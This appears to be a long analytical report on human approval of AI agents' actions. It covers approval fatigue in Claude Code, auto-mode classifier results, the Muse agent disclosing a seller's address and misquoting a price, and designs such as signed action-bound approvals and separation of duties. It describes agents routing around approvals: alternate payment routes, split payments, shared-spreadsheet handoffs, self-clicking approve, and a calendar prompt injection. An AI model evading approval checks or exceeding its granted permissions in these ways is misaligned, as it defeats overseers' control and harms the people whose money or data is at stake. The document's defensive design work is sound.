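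She can save more time by telling the software to always allow a certain supplier, or by turning the prompts off. If she clicks by habit, harmful bills still reach her, but her error rate, q, goes up. A standing permission lets one kind of payment go through without an approver, and turning off the prompts does this for every payment, so both raise u. Clicking by habit is harder to detect afterwards, because the log shows a long list of approvals that look like considered decisions.

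### What Claude Code's users do

The best figures on this come from the coding agent Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users are careless. Most commands are routine, and if 97% of them are harmless, an attentive reviewer would approve about as many. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence of carelessness, but it has other explanations too. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, but she has little reason to reject a command that lists files. A plan also describes the intended outcome, which a prompt for one command usually doesn't.

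Many users have also set up rules to skip approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for running programming languages that are nearly as broad. It is unclear from the wording whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about 24% of users have broad rules. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

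Another figure, 62%, covers everyone who has ever used the mode without permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, even once for something harmless, so it is weak evidence of how they work now. The more important figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed. Some of these sessions may run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little damage, but Anthropic does not say how many.

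### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out whether people read the permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

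The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, which it offers as a replacement for manual approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than the check blocked alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. The testers and the check therefore tended to miss the same commands, so adding a person who reviews like these testers would stop very few more.

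The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but so could selection, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. Fatigue can't be the main problem, though, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

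There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic was evaluating its own replacement for manual approval a week before making it the default on several plans, and the company benefits if customers leave Claude running for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a deleted file and may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The experiment also compared manual approval with its replacement only on dangerous commands, where a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison, the software developer, accepted that people can't safely approve an endless series of actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous ones still got past Anthropic's check. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's broader claims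 about security.

The gap is so large that most of these objections probably wouldn't change the direction of the result. If real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about 59% of them, compared with 11% for the check.

Manual approval looks less effective in light of the usage data. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and users miss 86.4% of dangerous commands in the rest, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − q)(1 − u), gives 89.8% getting through. This assumes dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session.

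### A permission that covered more than the user expected

A standing permission may cover actions that the user who granted it didn't expect. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new AI agent Muse handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. He was selling a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup for that evening. The buyer arrived at about 9.15 and twelve minutes later received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and the buyer left a negative rating. Robb learned of the sale only afterwards.

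Robb had given Muse an "always allow" permission. He explained in the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) that he had thought it would still check with him before sharing his address or accepting an offer. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds that Muse had offered him a choice between one-time and permanent permission. He allowed Muse to send messages to interested buyers automatically. The messages followed a template that contained the pickup address he had entered himself.

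The permission covered sending messages, but Robb cared about what the messages would do. A message can disclose an address or commit the sender to a sale. The finance officer would face the same problem if she let the purchasing agent email suppliers without asking. An email saying "We accept your quote of $14,000" might bind the company to a payment she has not approved.

Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. According to Robb, it also promised to explain the permission more clearly. Both sides can be right, because the software did ask for permission and Robb gave it, but he misunderstood what he was agreeing to. That defence does not apply to another item, for which Muse apparently told a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that as an error.

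A later instruction may not undo a standing permission either. After the failed pickup, Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, then asked friends to test whether it had stopped. Muse gave the address to five more people, according to the Cypriot outlet Politis, which was relaying the Guardian's report. It is unclear whether the permission was still in force then. If it was, withdrawing it would have been more reliable than telling the agent to stop.

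Meta designed Muse with approval fatigue in mind, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse was to require approval for sensitive actions and let lower-risk tasks proceed once the user had authorised them. The approach is sensible, but it depends on sorting actions correctly by risk, and sending a message can be trivial or serious depending on its content.

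### Hospital barcodes

Hospitals ran into a similar problem two decades earlier. To prevent mix-ups, many introduced a system in which a nurse scans the barcodes on a drug and the patient's wristband. A computer compares both with the doctor's orders and warns the nurse if they don't match. The nurse can override the warning by giving a reason.

For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures, and examined a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses scanned a copy of the patient's barcode kept somewhere easier to reach than the wrist, or scanned drugs for several patients in advance.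 Some hospitals also required a second nurse's approval for high-risk drugs, but staff could override this requirement, or the second nurse could confirm without looking at the drug.

In the logs, staff overrode the drug check for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations and the patient check in 4.2% of cases. Most of the recorded reasons were technical. In 77% of the drug overrides, the barcode would not scan for unspecified reasons, and in another 16% it was missing or unreadable. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Staff recorded that scanning was slower or harder than another method for only 35 of nearly 32,000 drug overrides. But they had to justify each override to their employer, so few would have written that they were in a hurry.

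Koppel and colleagues warn that these percentages do not measure how common workarounds are. Many overrides were legitimate, such as when a barcode was missing. Conversely, when a nurse scanned a copy of a wristband, the record looked like a proper check. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients.

Koppel and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of the workarounds. Most saved time, and they thought some might help patients, for example when a drug was needed urgently. The check was also useful, because in one year nearly 24,000 warnings at the four hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were about to do. This made a strong case for making the check easier to use, and they concluded that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it".

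Better equipment had not solved the problem by 2021, when Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* summarised a study of two wards at a Norwegian hospital. Researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications, and the nurses did not follow the barcode policy in more than half of the observations.

### Machine guards in German factories

Factory machines have guards and switches that stop them when someone opens a door or reaches inside. In 2004 the German accident insurers surveyed safety inspectors, company safety specialists and people attending training courses about how often people bypassed these devices. The 940 respondents estimated that 37% of the devices were bypassed permanently or at times (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*). The company specialists estimated just under a third. Respondents also thought that about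 a third of firms tolerated the practice.

These are estimates by people who know the factories, and nobody counted the devices. The insurers did examine 202 machines in detail, but they chose machines on which someone had already found or admitted tampering, so the sample can't show how common tampering is. It does show that tampering was not confined to old equipment, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later.

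In the survey, 43% of the answers about why people defeated the guards concerned time, including faster work, pressure to perform and higher output. People defeated guards especially often when setting up a machine, perhaps because the operator needs to see the work and the guard is in the way. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much of the tampering to machines that offer no safe way to set them up, adjust them or find faults. An operator who has to do one of these jobs on such a machine can't finish it without breaking the rule.

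EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) describes a newer survey of 840 company safety specialists, which ran from late 2019 to summer 2022 and found tampering on more than a quarter of machines. It linked the tampering to about 10,000 injuries a year. This doesn't show that tampering had become less common since the first survey, which reported a share of devices rather than machines, because a machine can have several devices. The first survey also concentrated on metalworking.

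### Why the approved route loses

In all three settings, the approved route takes more effort than bypassing it. The nurse has to wake a patient to reach his wristband, the machine operator has to keep stopping the machine, and the programmer has to interrupt other work to read a command. Bypassing the approved route saves that effort immediately and every time, while the harm comes rarely, later, and often to somebody else.

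The machine operators who tamper with guards are often the ones who would lose a hand, so a personal stake isn't enough to make people follow a check. That weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands only because they had nothing to lose, although some of them would surely have read more carefully if their own projects had been at risk.

Effort is only part of the explanation. Some nurses did not know the policy, and some relied so heavily on the scanner that they skipped checks they should have made themselves. In the German factories, managers who wanted the output tolerated tampering. But telling people to try harder does little to reduce the effort that checks require, and Koppel and colleagues doubted that repeating old rules or adding new ones would reduce workarounds.

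### Handing the approvals to an automatic check

Anthropic's "auto mode" removes most of the effort of approving actions by having a second AI model review each one that isn't plainly low-risk before it runs. The second model sees the user's messages and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

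The second pass reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic, the first pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two passes together. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second pass raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both passes could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. After an outside firm, Apollo Research, tested it with artificial attacks, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

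Auto mode also limits the damage from permissions the user granted earlier. Claude Code normally applies a user's own rules before any other check, so a rule that allows every shell command would let even the most dangerous ones run unreviewed. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules is bound to be incomplete.

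The broad rules remain in the user's settings, though, and apply again as soon as she leaves auto mode. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. If a user switches to manual approval to do this, some of the commands she meant to review may run without a prompt unless she deletes the broad rules first.

Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reads every request, switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression". Its testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were clicking through dozens of prompts. An engineer reviewing one important change can give it more attention. She also knows what she meant, so she is well placed to correct a common mistake by the automatic check. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as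 one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Fewer prompts or automatic review

An organisation that wants to keep a human approver can send her fewer prompts and give her more information about each one. Fewer prompts alone are not enough, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they got tired. Better information seems to help more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the consequences of an action wrongly approved less than half as many requests as those who saw only a short description. But forbidden requests were common in that test, and someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand will find it harder to stay suspicious.

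Reducing the number of prompts also requires a way to choose which requests the approver sees. Suppose the company's rule picks out 80% of harmful bills and the finance officer catches 60% of those. She stops 48% of all harmful bills, and 52% get through. To match a check that misses 11%, the rule and the officer would each have to catch about 94%.

If the company runs an automatic check on every bill and also sends the selected ones to the officer, only 5.7% gets through, provided the check and the officer make independent mistakes. The overlap in mistakes in Anthropic's experiment suggests the real figure would be closer to 11%. The officer adds most when she has information the check lacks, such as from a phone call with the supplier, and least when she relies on the same information as the check.

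Automatic review is easiest to justify when the realistic alternative is no review. A check that misses 17% is still a great improvement for the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed. The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to turn off permission checks altogether.

Letting a model approve actions is harder to justify when the rule exists to get a particular person's judgment. A programmer who approves commands on her own computer is mostly protecting her own work, so she can reasonably delegate the task. The finance officer, however, is protecting the company's money. If she lets a model approve the $14,000 bill, the payment goes out without the consent the rule requires, however accurate the model is. The company may decide to accept that, but she doesn't have the authority to decide it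 herself by changing a setting.

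## Technical designs that tie approval to the action

Suppose an officer must approve an AI agent's payments by clicking a button in the harness, the software that runs the agent. If only the harness checks for her approval, anyone who can change its settings can remove the requirement, and any program that has the bank's token can pay without her approval. The company can avoid both problems by making the program that releases the money require proof that she approved the payment.

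### The purchasing agent redesigned

In the original arrangement, the harness holds the bank's token and sends it with every transfer order. The company starts by setting up a payment service, a small separate program, and having the bank issue a new token so that old copies stop working. Only the payment service holds the new token, so the agent can request a payment but can't make one. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes the same separation for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. There, the tool servers hold the credentials and never return them to the agent, so nobody can trick the agent into leaking them.

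Next, the payment service refuses any payment above $10,000 that arrives without an approval. The approval is a short record containing the supplier's account number, the amount and currency, the bill number, an expiry time and a serial number. The officer's phone signs the record with a secret key, and the service checks the signature. If she approves the $14,000 bill at two o'clock, the record might expire at six. This is an action-bound approval, valid only for one exact action and for a limited time. Narasimha's design achieves the same effect with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the name of the tool and the details of the request, which changes if any of them change.

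Each approval works once. The service marks the serial number as used before it sends the transfer order. If it did this afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave a paid bill with an approval that still looked unused. Marking the number first means a crash can leave an approved bill unpaid, and somebody then has to check with the bank.

The officer approves the payment in an app the agent cannot write to. If she approved by typing "yes" in the agent's chat or by replying to an email, the agent might be able to produce the same message itself. The app also gets the payment details from the payment service, so she sees the payment the service would carry out rather than the agent's description of it.

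If a manager approves a $14,000 payment and the supplier then adds $600 for freight, the new request doesn't match the record of her approval, and the payment service refuses it until she approves $14,600. But anything the record leaves out can change without her consent. If the record gave the supplier's name but no account number, someone who edited the supplier database after she approved the payment could redirect the money.

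Exact approvals are awkward when the details aren't known in advance. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. The agent finds a fare of $847. Asking the user to confirm that fare requires another prompt, while approving anything up to $1,500 lets the agent choose the fare. A bill states its amount, so the finance officer has no reason to approve a range.

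The user might also cancel the trip halfway through, and Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to withdraw the agent's authority to pay when that happens. In the purchasing example, if the officer learns at three o'clock that the bill is a duplicate, the approval remains valid for three more hours. The app therefore needs a way to cancel the approval, and the service has to check for cancellations just before it pays.

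The company may not have to build all of this, because many banks already let business customers require one user to enter a payment and another to release it. If the agent can only enter payments, and only the officer can release those above $10,000, the bank enforces the rule.

### When the agent tries another way to pay

Suppose the officer hasn't answered and the agent tries other tools. It marks the bill as due in the accounting program, but that program can no longer access the account directly. The payment has to go through the payment service, which rejects it because it has no approval. The agent then opens the bank's website in a browser, but it has no login. Finally, it tries the company card, which works unless the company has cancelled the card or capped it at $10,000.

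The company therefore still has to find the other routes, but now it only has to list the tokens, logins, cards and people that can move its money, rather than every side effect of every tool. Its bank and card issuer can supply most of that list.

Delegating the task doesn't help the agent either. If it asks the payroll agent to pay the supplier, the payroll agent must send the request to the same service, which refuses it too. If the officer has approved the bill, the payroll agent can present her approval, but only to make that payment once. The approval record resembles Hardy's capabilities because the authority comes with the request and doesn't depend on the program's other permissions. This protection fails if the company exempts the payroll agent from approvals altogether so that salaries go out on time. A safer exemption would cover only payments to employees' registered accounts.

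In the earlier calculation, 28% of harmful bills got through, partly because a requester had a 20% chance of finding a route with no approver on it. If the redesign cut that 20% to 2%, the total would fall to 11.8%, and the officer would have approved most of those bills herself.

Narasimha's published architecture leaves approval out of its last check. When an agent asks to restart a program in a live system, a gateway (a program that all of its requests have to pass through) holds the request until an engineer approves that exact restart. Behind the gateway, the cluster applies its own rules, which forbid agents to delete programs or reduce them to zero running copies. Those rules still apply if an agent uses a stolen credential to bypass the gateway. But the published rules do not test for approval, so if the credential carried permission to restart programs, the cluster would allow a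 restart that no engineer had approved. The payment service avoids this gap by checking the officer's signature itself.

### Where the check should run

The payment service can determine exactly what a payment would do but has very little information about why the agent requested it. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant tries to open the salary record and then to send an email.

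A check beside the model can read the recipient's address and block the email. But it can't detect that an invitation prompted the email unless another program supplies that information, and it never runs if a second agent sends the email by another path. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. A check in the harness that records where each piece of text came from can determine that the user asked only for a summary. Only a check at the email service can refuse a message that bypassed the harness.

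| Place | What it sees | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (training and instructions) | The conversation so far | Limits it has forgotten or been talked out of | No separate check to run, but no guarantee |
| Harness | The task, earlier steps and details of each call | Calls from other programs | Low to moderate delay; each harness needs its own version |
| Gateway | The tool, its details and the caller's credential | The user's purpose, and calls that go around it | Moderate delay; another system to maintain |
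| Service | The exact operation | The purpose, and often the person behind the credential | Low to moderate delay; someone must change the service |

Surapani and colleagues rated the delays rather than measuring them. They recommend combining several checks, and an action-bound approval is one way to connect those checks. The harness collects the context, the officer judges it, and the service only has to compare her signed record with the payment.

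Some evidence suggests that the model alone offers little protection. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. A separate check, the Open Agent Passport, compared each transfer with a signed list of permitted actions. On the easiest level, where the check allowed almost everything, contestants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). On the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check and runs the contest, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

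The comparison is less impressive than it looks because, on the hardest level, the agent had no permitted actions and a spending limit of $0, so a legitimate transfer would have failed too. The result shows that no one got past the check by persuading the model, but not how well the check separates good payments from bad ones, which matters to a company that has to pay its suppliers. Contestants also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed.

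### Approval along a chain of agents

The payment service protects one bank account, but a company may want a general rule for any task that passes from agent to agent. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, a team from Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, propose one. An action needs a person's approval if any agent in the chain would need it, and the chain may use only the tools that every member is permitted to use. For three agents this gives

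T = T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ T₃

H = H₁ ∨ H₂ ∨ H₃

T₁ is the set of tools the first agent may use, and ∩ keeps only the tools that appear in every set. H₁ is 1 if the first agent needs approval for the action and 0 if it doesn't, and ∨ gives 1 if any value is 1.

Suppose the purchasing agent passes the $14,000 bill to an accounting agent, which passes it to the payroll agent:

| | Permitted tools | Approval needed for this payment? |
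|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Read bills, email suppliers, pay | Yes |
| Accounting agent | Read bills, edit the ledger, pay | No |
| Payroll agent | Read staff records, pay | No |
| Whole chain | Pay | Yes |

The algorithm first rejects chains longer than a set limit. It then combines the rules of the chain's members, refuses the action if the chain lacks a tool the action needs, and asks for approval if human approval is required (H = 1) and nobody has given it. The payroll agent could have paid the bill without approval if it had been acting on its own behalf, but because the purchasing agent started the task, the payroll agent has to wait for the finance officer to approve the payment.

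A chain of agents can use a tool only if every agent in it has permission. If the accounting agent had no permission to pay, the algorithm would refuse the payment even with the officer's approval. This stops an agent from using another agent's permissions, but it also prevents delegation to an agent that has a permission the first one lacks, which is a common reason to delegate. To allow such tasks, the company would have to give every agent in the chain permission to pay, and each extra permission could become a new way around the officer. The signed approval in the redesigned example avoids this because the accounting agent only has to pass it on.

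Tripathi and colleagues also have each agent pass on a budget no larger than its own, but they note that limiting each call separately isn't enough. An agent with $100 left could call three helpers at once and give each of them $100. They therefore require that what the agent hands out and what it keeps total no more than $100. The $10,000 threshold also needs to apply to the agents' combined payments, or three agents could each pay a supplier $9,000 without approval.

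The paper proves that delegation can't bypass human approval in any chain the algorithm evaluates, provided the algorithm has a complete list of the chain's members. If any member's H is 1, the combined H is 1, and the algorithm checks for approval before it allows the action.

Suppose the accounting agent, instead of calling the payroll agent, adds the bill to a shared spreadsheet of payments due, and the payroll agent reads the spreadsheet that evening. The algorithm now evaluates a chain with one member, the payroll agent, which may pay without approval, so the $14,000 goes out. The proof is still correct, but the calculation never included the purchasing agent's rule. A program that sends the bank a valid token without running the algorithm at all would also get the payment through. The proof therefore assumes complete mediation, which the company has to supply. Tripathi and colleagues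 acknowledge that they haven't proved that the check can't be bypassed in a real implementation, and they say that agents with shared memory need further analysis.

In a test on 1,936 actions, of which 842 broke some policy, the system blocked, restricted or held for approval 94.8% of those 842, compared with 67.1% for a simpler system based on users' roles and lists of permitted tools. It caught all 104 attempts to escape a restriction by going through another agent, and 121 of 128 actions that affected the outside world and lacked the required approval.

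The seven misses happened mainly because an action lacked the label marking it as risky. This set H to 0 instead of 1, so the algorithm reached the wrong result even though it combined its inputs correctly. A company using such a system has to keep its labels accurate and send every call through the check. The system also interfered with 4.2% of permitted actions, twice the simpler system's rate, and agents finished 86.9% of tasks instead of 90.7%. The designers chose the test cases themselves, so the catch rate could be lower on attacks they did not anticipate.

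### Payment confirmation and multi-party authorization

Banks in the European Union have used action-bound approval on a large scale since September 2019, when the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 began to apply. For most online payments, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee before she confirms. Her confirmation produces a code that works once and only for that amount and payee. If she confirms €140 to a bookshop, nobody can use the code to take €1,400 or to pay someone else. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees.

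The regulation lets banks skip the confirmation for online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many can go through in a row or their total value. Banks may also skip it for payees on the customer's trusted list. That list works like an "always allow this supplier" button, except that the customer has to confirm her identity again to add a payee or otherwise change the list. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this kind of protection for changes to access lists. Another exception covers payment systems built for companies, if the authorities are satisfied that they are at least as secure, so the company in the purchasing example can't assume that its own payments require the confirmation.

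An EU payer usually confirms her own payment, so the rule doesn't require anyone else to approve it. The rule also can't protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because the code matches exactly what she agreed to.

Google requires a second person to approve some sensitive operations on its own systems. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), by the Google engineers Heather Adkins, Betsy Beyer and colleagues, calls this multi-party authorization. It recommends asking for approval of narrow, specific operations rather than broad access where possible, because the second person then has a much better idea of what she is permitting. If the purchasing agent needs to pay one bill, approval to "use the payment system this afternoon" would also let it pay any other.

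The book also considers an attacker who has taken over employees' workstations and could use one to make a request and another to approve it. To prevent this, it proposes requiring a further confirmation from a separate, better protected device, such as a phone. The same precaution matters for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. If such an agent runs on the finance officer's laptop and the approval app is open there too, the agent may be able to click "approve" itself.

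### What the check costs in time

Companies may hesitate to check every action because agents take so many. Uchibeke timed the Open Agent Passport on 1,000 requests in each of several configurations. The online version took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide, and 99% of decisions took less than 80. These figures exclude the time a request takes to travel to the server and back. A version that ran on the user's own machine took a median of 174 milliseconds, mostly because it had to start a new program for each decision. Tripathi and colleagues measured a median of 71 milliseconds for their system, compared with 38 for the simpler one.

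Checking 200 actions would add about 11 seconds to a task at 53 milliseconds per check, or about 35 seconds at 174 milliseconds. Either delay is noticeable but small next to the time the agent spends on the actions themselves. Surapani and colleagues are more worried about delay, since checks that trace where data came from could take hundreds of milliseconds. They suggest a quick check for clearly low-risk actions and a full one for the rest. Anyone who can make a dangerous action look routine could then avoid the full check.

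None of these measurements includes the time a person takes to respond. The Open Agent Passport's specification includes an outcome that sends an action to a person for approval, but the published software did not yet implement it. If the finance officer takes twenty minutes to answer, the software adds a negligible share of the delay. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave the check out of the payment service, which handles only payments, but speed may matter for an agent that reads thousands of files.

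### Unknown routes

A company can't put a check on a route it doesn't know about, so Narasimha blocks every connection except those on an approved list. His agents can contact only the gateway, the AI model they run on and the system that looks up internet addresses. This blocks even a payment website that the company has forgotten about. The gateway also keeps a fingerprint of each tool's description and suspends the tool if the description changes, so the description can't change unnoticed after someone approves the tool.

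This limits the agent but not the people around it. An agent with no network access beyond the gateway can still write a message that leads a clerk to pay the bill with his own login, much as the Meta employee acted on an agent's answer. The new design lets the company look for such routes, because every payment above $10,000 should have a matching approval. An accountant can compare the bank and card statements with the payment service's records each week, and a payment without a match reveals a route that nobody had listed. The comparison also provides a first estimate of u, the chance that a requester finds and uses an unchecked route, though it won't reveal routes that nobody has used yet.

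### Harm built from permitted steps

The agent could also ask the payment service for two payments of $7,000. Neither needs approval, and each request is what it appears to be. Uchibeke acknowledges that his system has this weakness because it judges each call separately, and says a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

A running total works well for payments. If the service adds up everything a supplier has received in the past twelve months, the second $7,000 brings the total to $14,000 and needs the officer's approval. So does the second monthly bill from the supplier who always charges $9,000. The officer would get more prompts, since every later bill from a regular supplier would also need approval. The company could reduce these by having the officer approve a yearly amount for each regular supplier, but each bill would then be checked less carefully.

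Information is harder to count. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and a list of contacts may work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone, without any total crossing a threshold. They suggest a cruder rule, under which an agent that has read material from an untrusted source loses permission to send or change anything until somebody authorises it again. This would have stopped the calendar assistant's email, but it would also constantly interrupt a purchasing agent, because every supplier's bill comes from outside the company.

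### Misleading information on the approver's screen

An action-bound approval guarantees that the payment matches what the officer saw. If a fraudster sends a false bill with his own account number and she approves it, the service will pay that account. The design makes her judgment more important but doesn't by itself improve it.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt reading "Allow this action?" hides what the user needs to know. They would show the operation, its details, the kinds of data involved, what the user originally authorised and which sources influenced the request. The approver should be able to accept, refuse, narrow or edit the request. Narasimha adds the reason for the request and a preview of what would change.

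If the agent writes that reason, it deserves the least trust of anything on the screen. The officer learns more from other sources, such as a company record showing that this supplier's account number changed last week. She could then phone the supplier on the number she already has. The app should mark which lines the agent wrote, because a well-written explanation can make a false bill look routine.

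### When the approval service fails

If the payment service or the officer's app stops working, no large payment can go out. Even a service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. The Open Agent Passport blocks actions when its server is unavailable, though operators can choose to let them through during development or while moving to the new system, and the log records that choice. Leaving that setting on in normal use would let actions through without approval during every outage, which would also give attackers a reason to cause one. Surapani and colleagues describe how an attacker might do so by flooding the system with doubtful requests until it can't keep up.

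For the purchasing company, refusing is the better default. Most suppliers give a customer weeks to pay, and a second copy of the service on another machine would cover most breakdowns. A hospital or power company couldn't always wait, so it would need an exception agreed and tested in advance.

A service that accepts false approvals is more dangerous than one that has stopped working. Anyone who copies the officer's signing key can approve payments in her name, and anyone who controls the payment service can skip the signature check, because the service holds the bank's token. The company can limit the damage by asking the bank to enforce a daily ceiling that the payment service cannot raise. Suppose the ceiling is $50,000, the bank processes payments every day, and a thief steals the key on Friday evening. By the time the officer returns on Monday morning, the thief could have taken up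 to $200,000, which is the ceiling for each of the four days from Friday to Monday.

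## Rules for approvers, refusals and exceptions

The payment service can confirm that the finance officer signed for the $14,000, but not whether she also placed the order, whether a colleague refused the same bill yesterday, or whether the manager who wants it paid could have her replaced. Those problems require rules about people, and each rule blocks a way around approval but takes extra time or staff.

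### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever requests or carries out an action may not also approve it. Bookkeepers relied on it long before computers. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that armed forces worry mainly about leaked secrets and businesses about false records. Their policy for businesses requires separation of duties and lets staff change important records only through certified programs.

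In their example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented company for goods that never arrived. With the steps divided, several people would have to collude to commit the same fraud.

A purchasing agent can undo this division without touching the payment step. If it places orders, files invoices and marks goods as received, the officer judges the $14,000 bill using only the agent's own records. Warehouse staff should therefore record deliveries, using a login the agent doesn't have.

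Clark and Wilson also barred people from running a program if they certify it or decide who may use it. In the purchasing example, the administrator who sets the $10,000 limit could not make payments himself. He could still raise the limit as a favour to someone else, so changing it needs its own approval.

Separating the power to request from the power to approve takes more staff. If a company has only two clerks and gives each of them one of these powers, work stops whenever either is away. In reply to Clark and Wilson, Nash and Poland of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems described a case of dynamic separation of duty, in which what a person may do depends on what they have already done. Each clerk could then approve the other's bills but never their own. Nash and Poland also examined a widely used financial security product that separated duties sensibly but didn't meet Clark and Wilson's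 rules, so a company needn't follow those rules to the letter.

People can still collude, so Clark and Wilson suggested picking people at random for each step so that conspirators can't count on handling the same bill. A second AI agent is a poor substitute for a second person if it runs on the same model as the first and reads the same bill, because it will probably make the same mistakes.

### Refusals and appeals

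In the earlier calculation, a persistent requester gets 41% of harmful bills through if any of five people can approve a bill and nobody records refusals. If one person's refusal binds all five, this falls to 10%, provided the company assigns bills by rota and the requester can't pick the most lenient approver.

US law has a strict rule of this kind for the secret court that approves wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases. Under govinfo's *Title 50*, the official text of the statute, if one of the court's eleven judges denies an application, none of the other ten may hear it alone. The judge who denies it must immediately write down every reason. The government can then ask a separate three-judge court to review the denial, and after that the Supreme Court. The full court may also rehear a case if a majority of its judges order it.

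The European Union's rules on arms exports are looser. *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (Council of the European Union, 2008) requires a member state that refuses an export licence to tell the others and explain why. For three years, any state that wants to license an "essentially identical" deal must first consult the one that refused. It can still go ahead, but it must send that state a detailed explanation. An arms maker therefore can't easily hide a refusal, though another government may still approve the deal. Disclosure of this kind, which the FDA considered and dropped for medical review boards, suits approvers who don't answer to a common superior. Approvers within a company do, so the company can make one approver's refusal binding on the others.

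Either version depends on recognising a resubmitted request. If the payment service compares only bill numbers, it will treat the $14,000 bill as a new request when the supplier reissues it under a new number. Matching on the supplier and the goods would catch the reissued bill, but it would also flag some honest corrections, which a person would then have to review.

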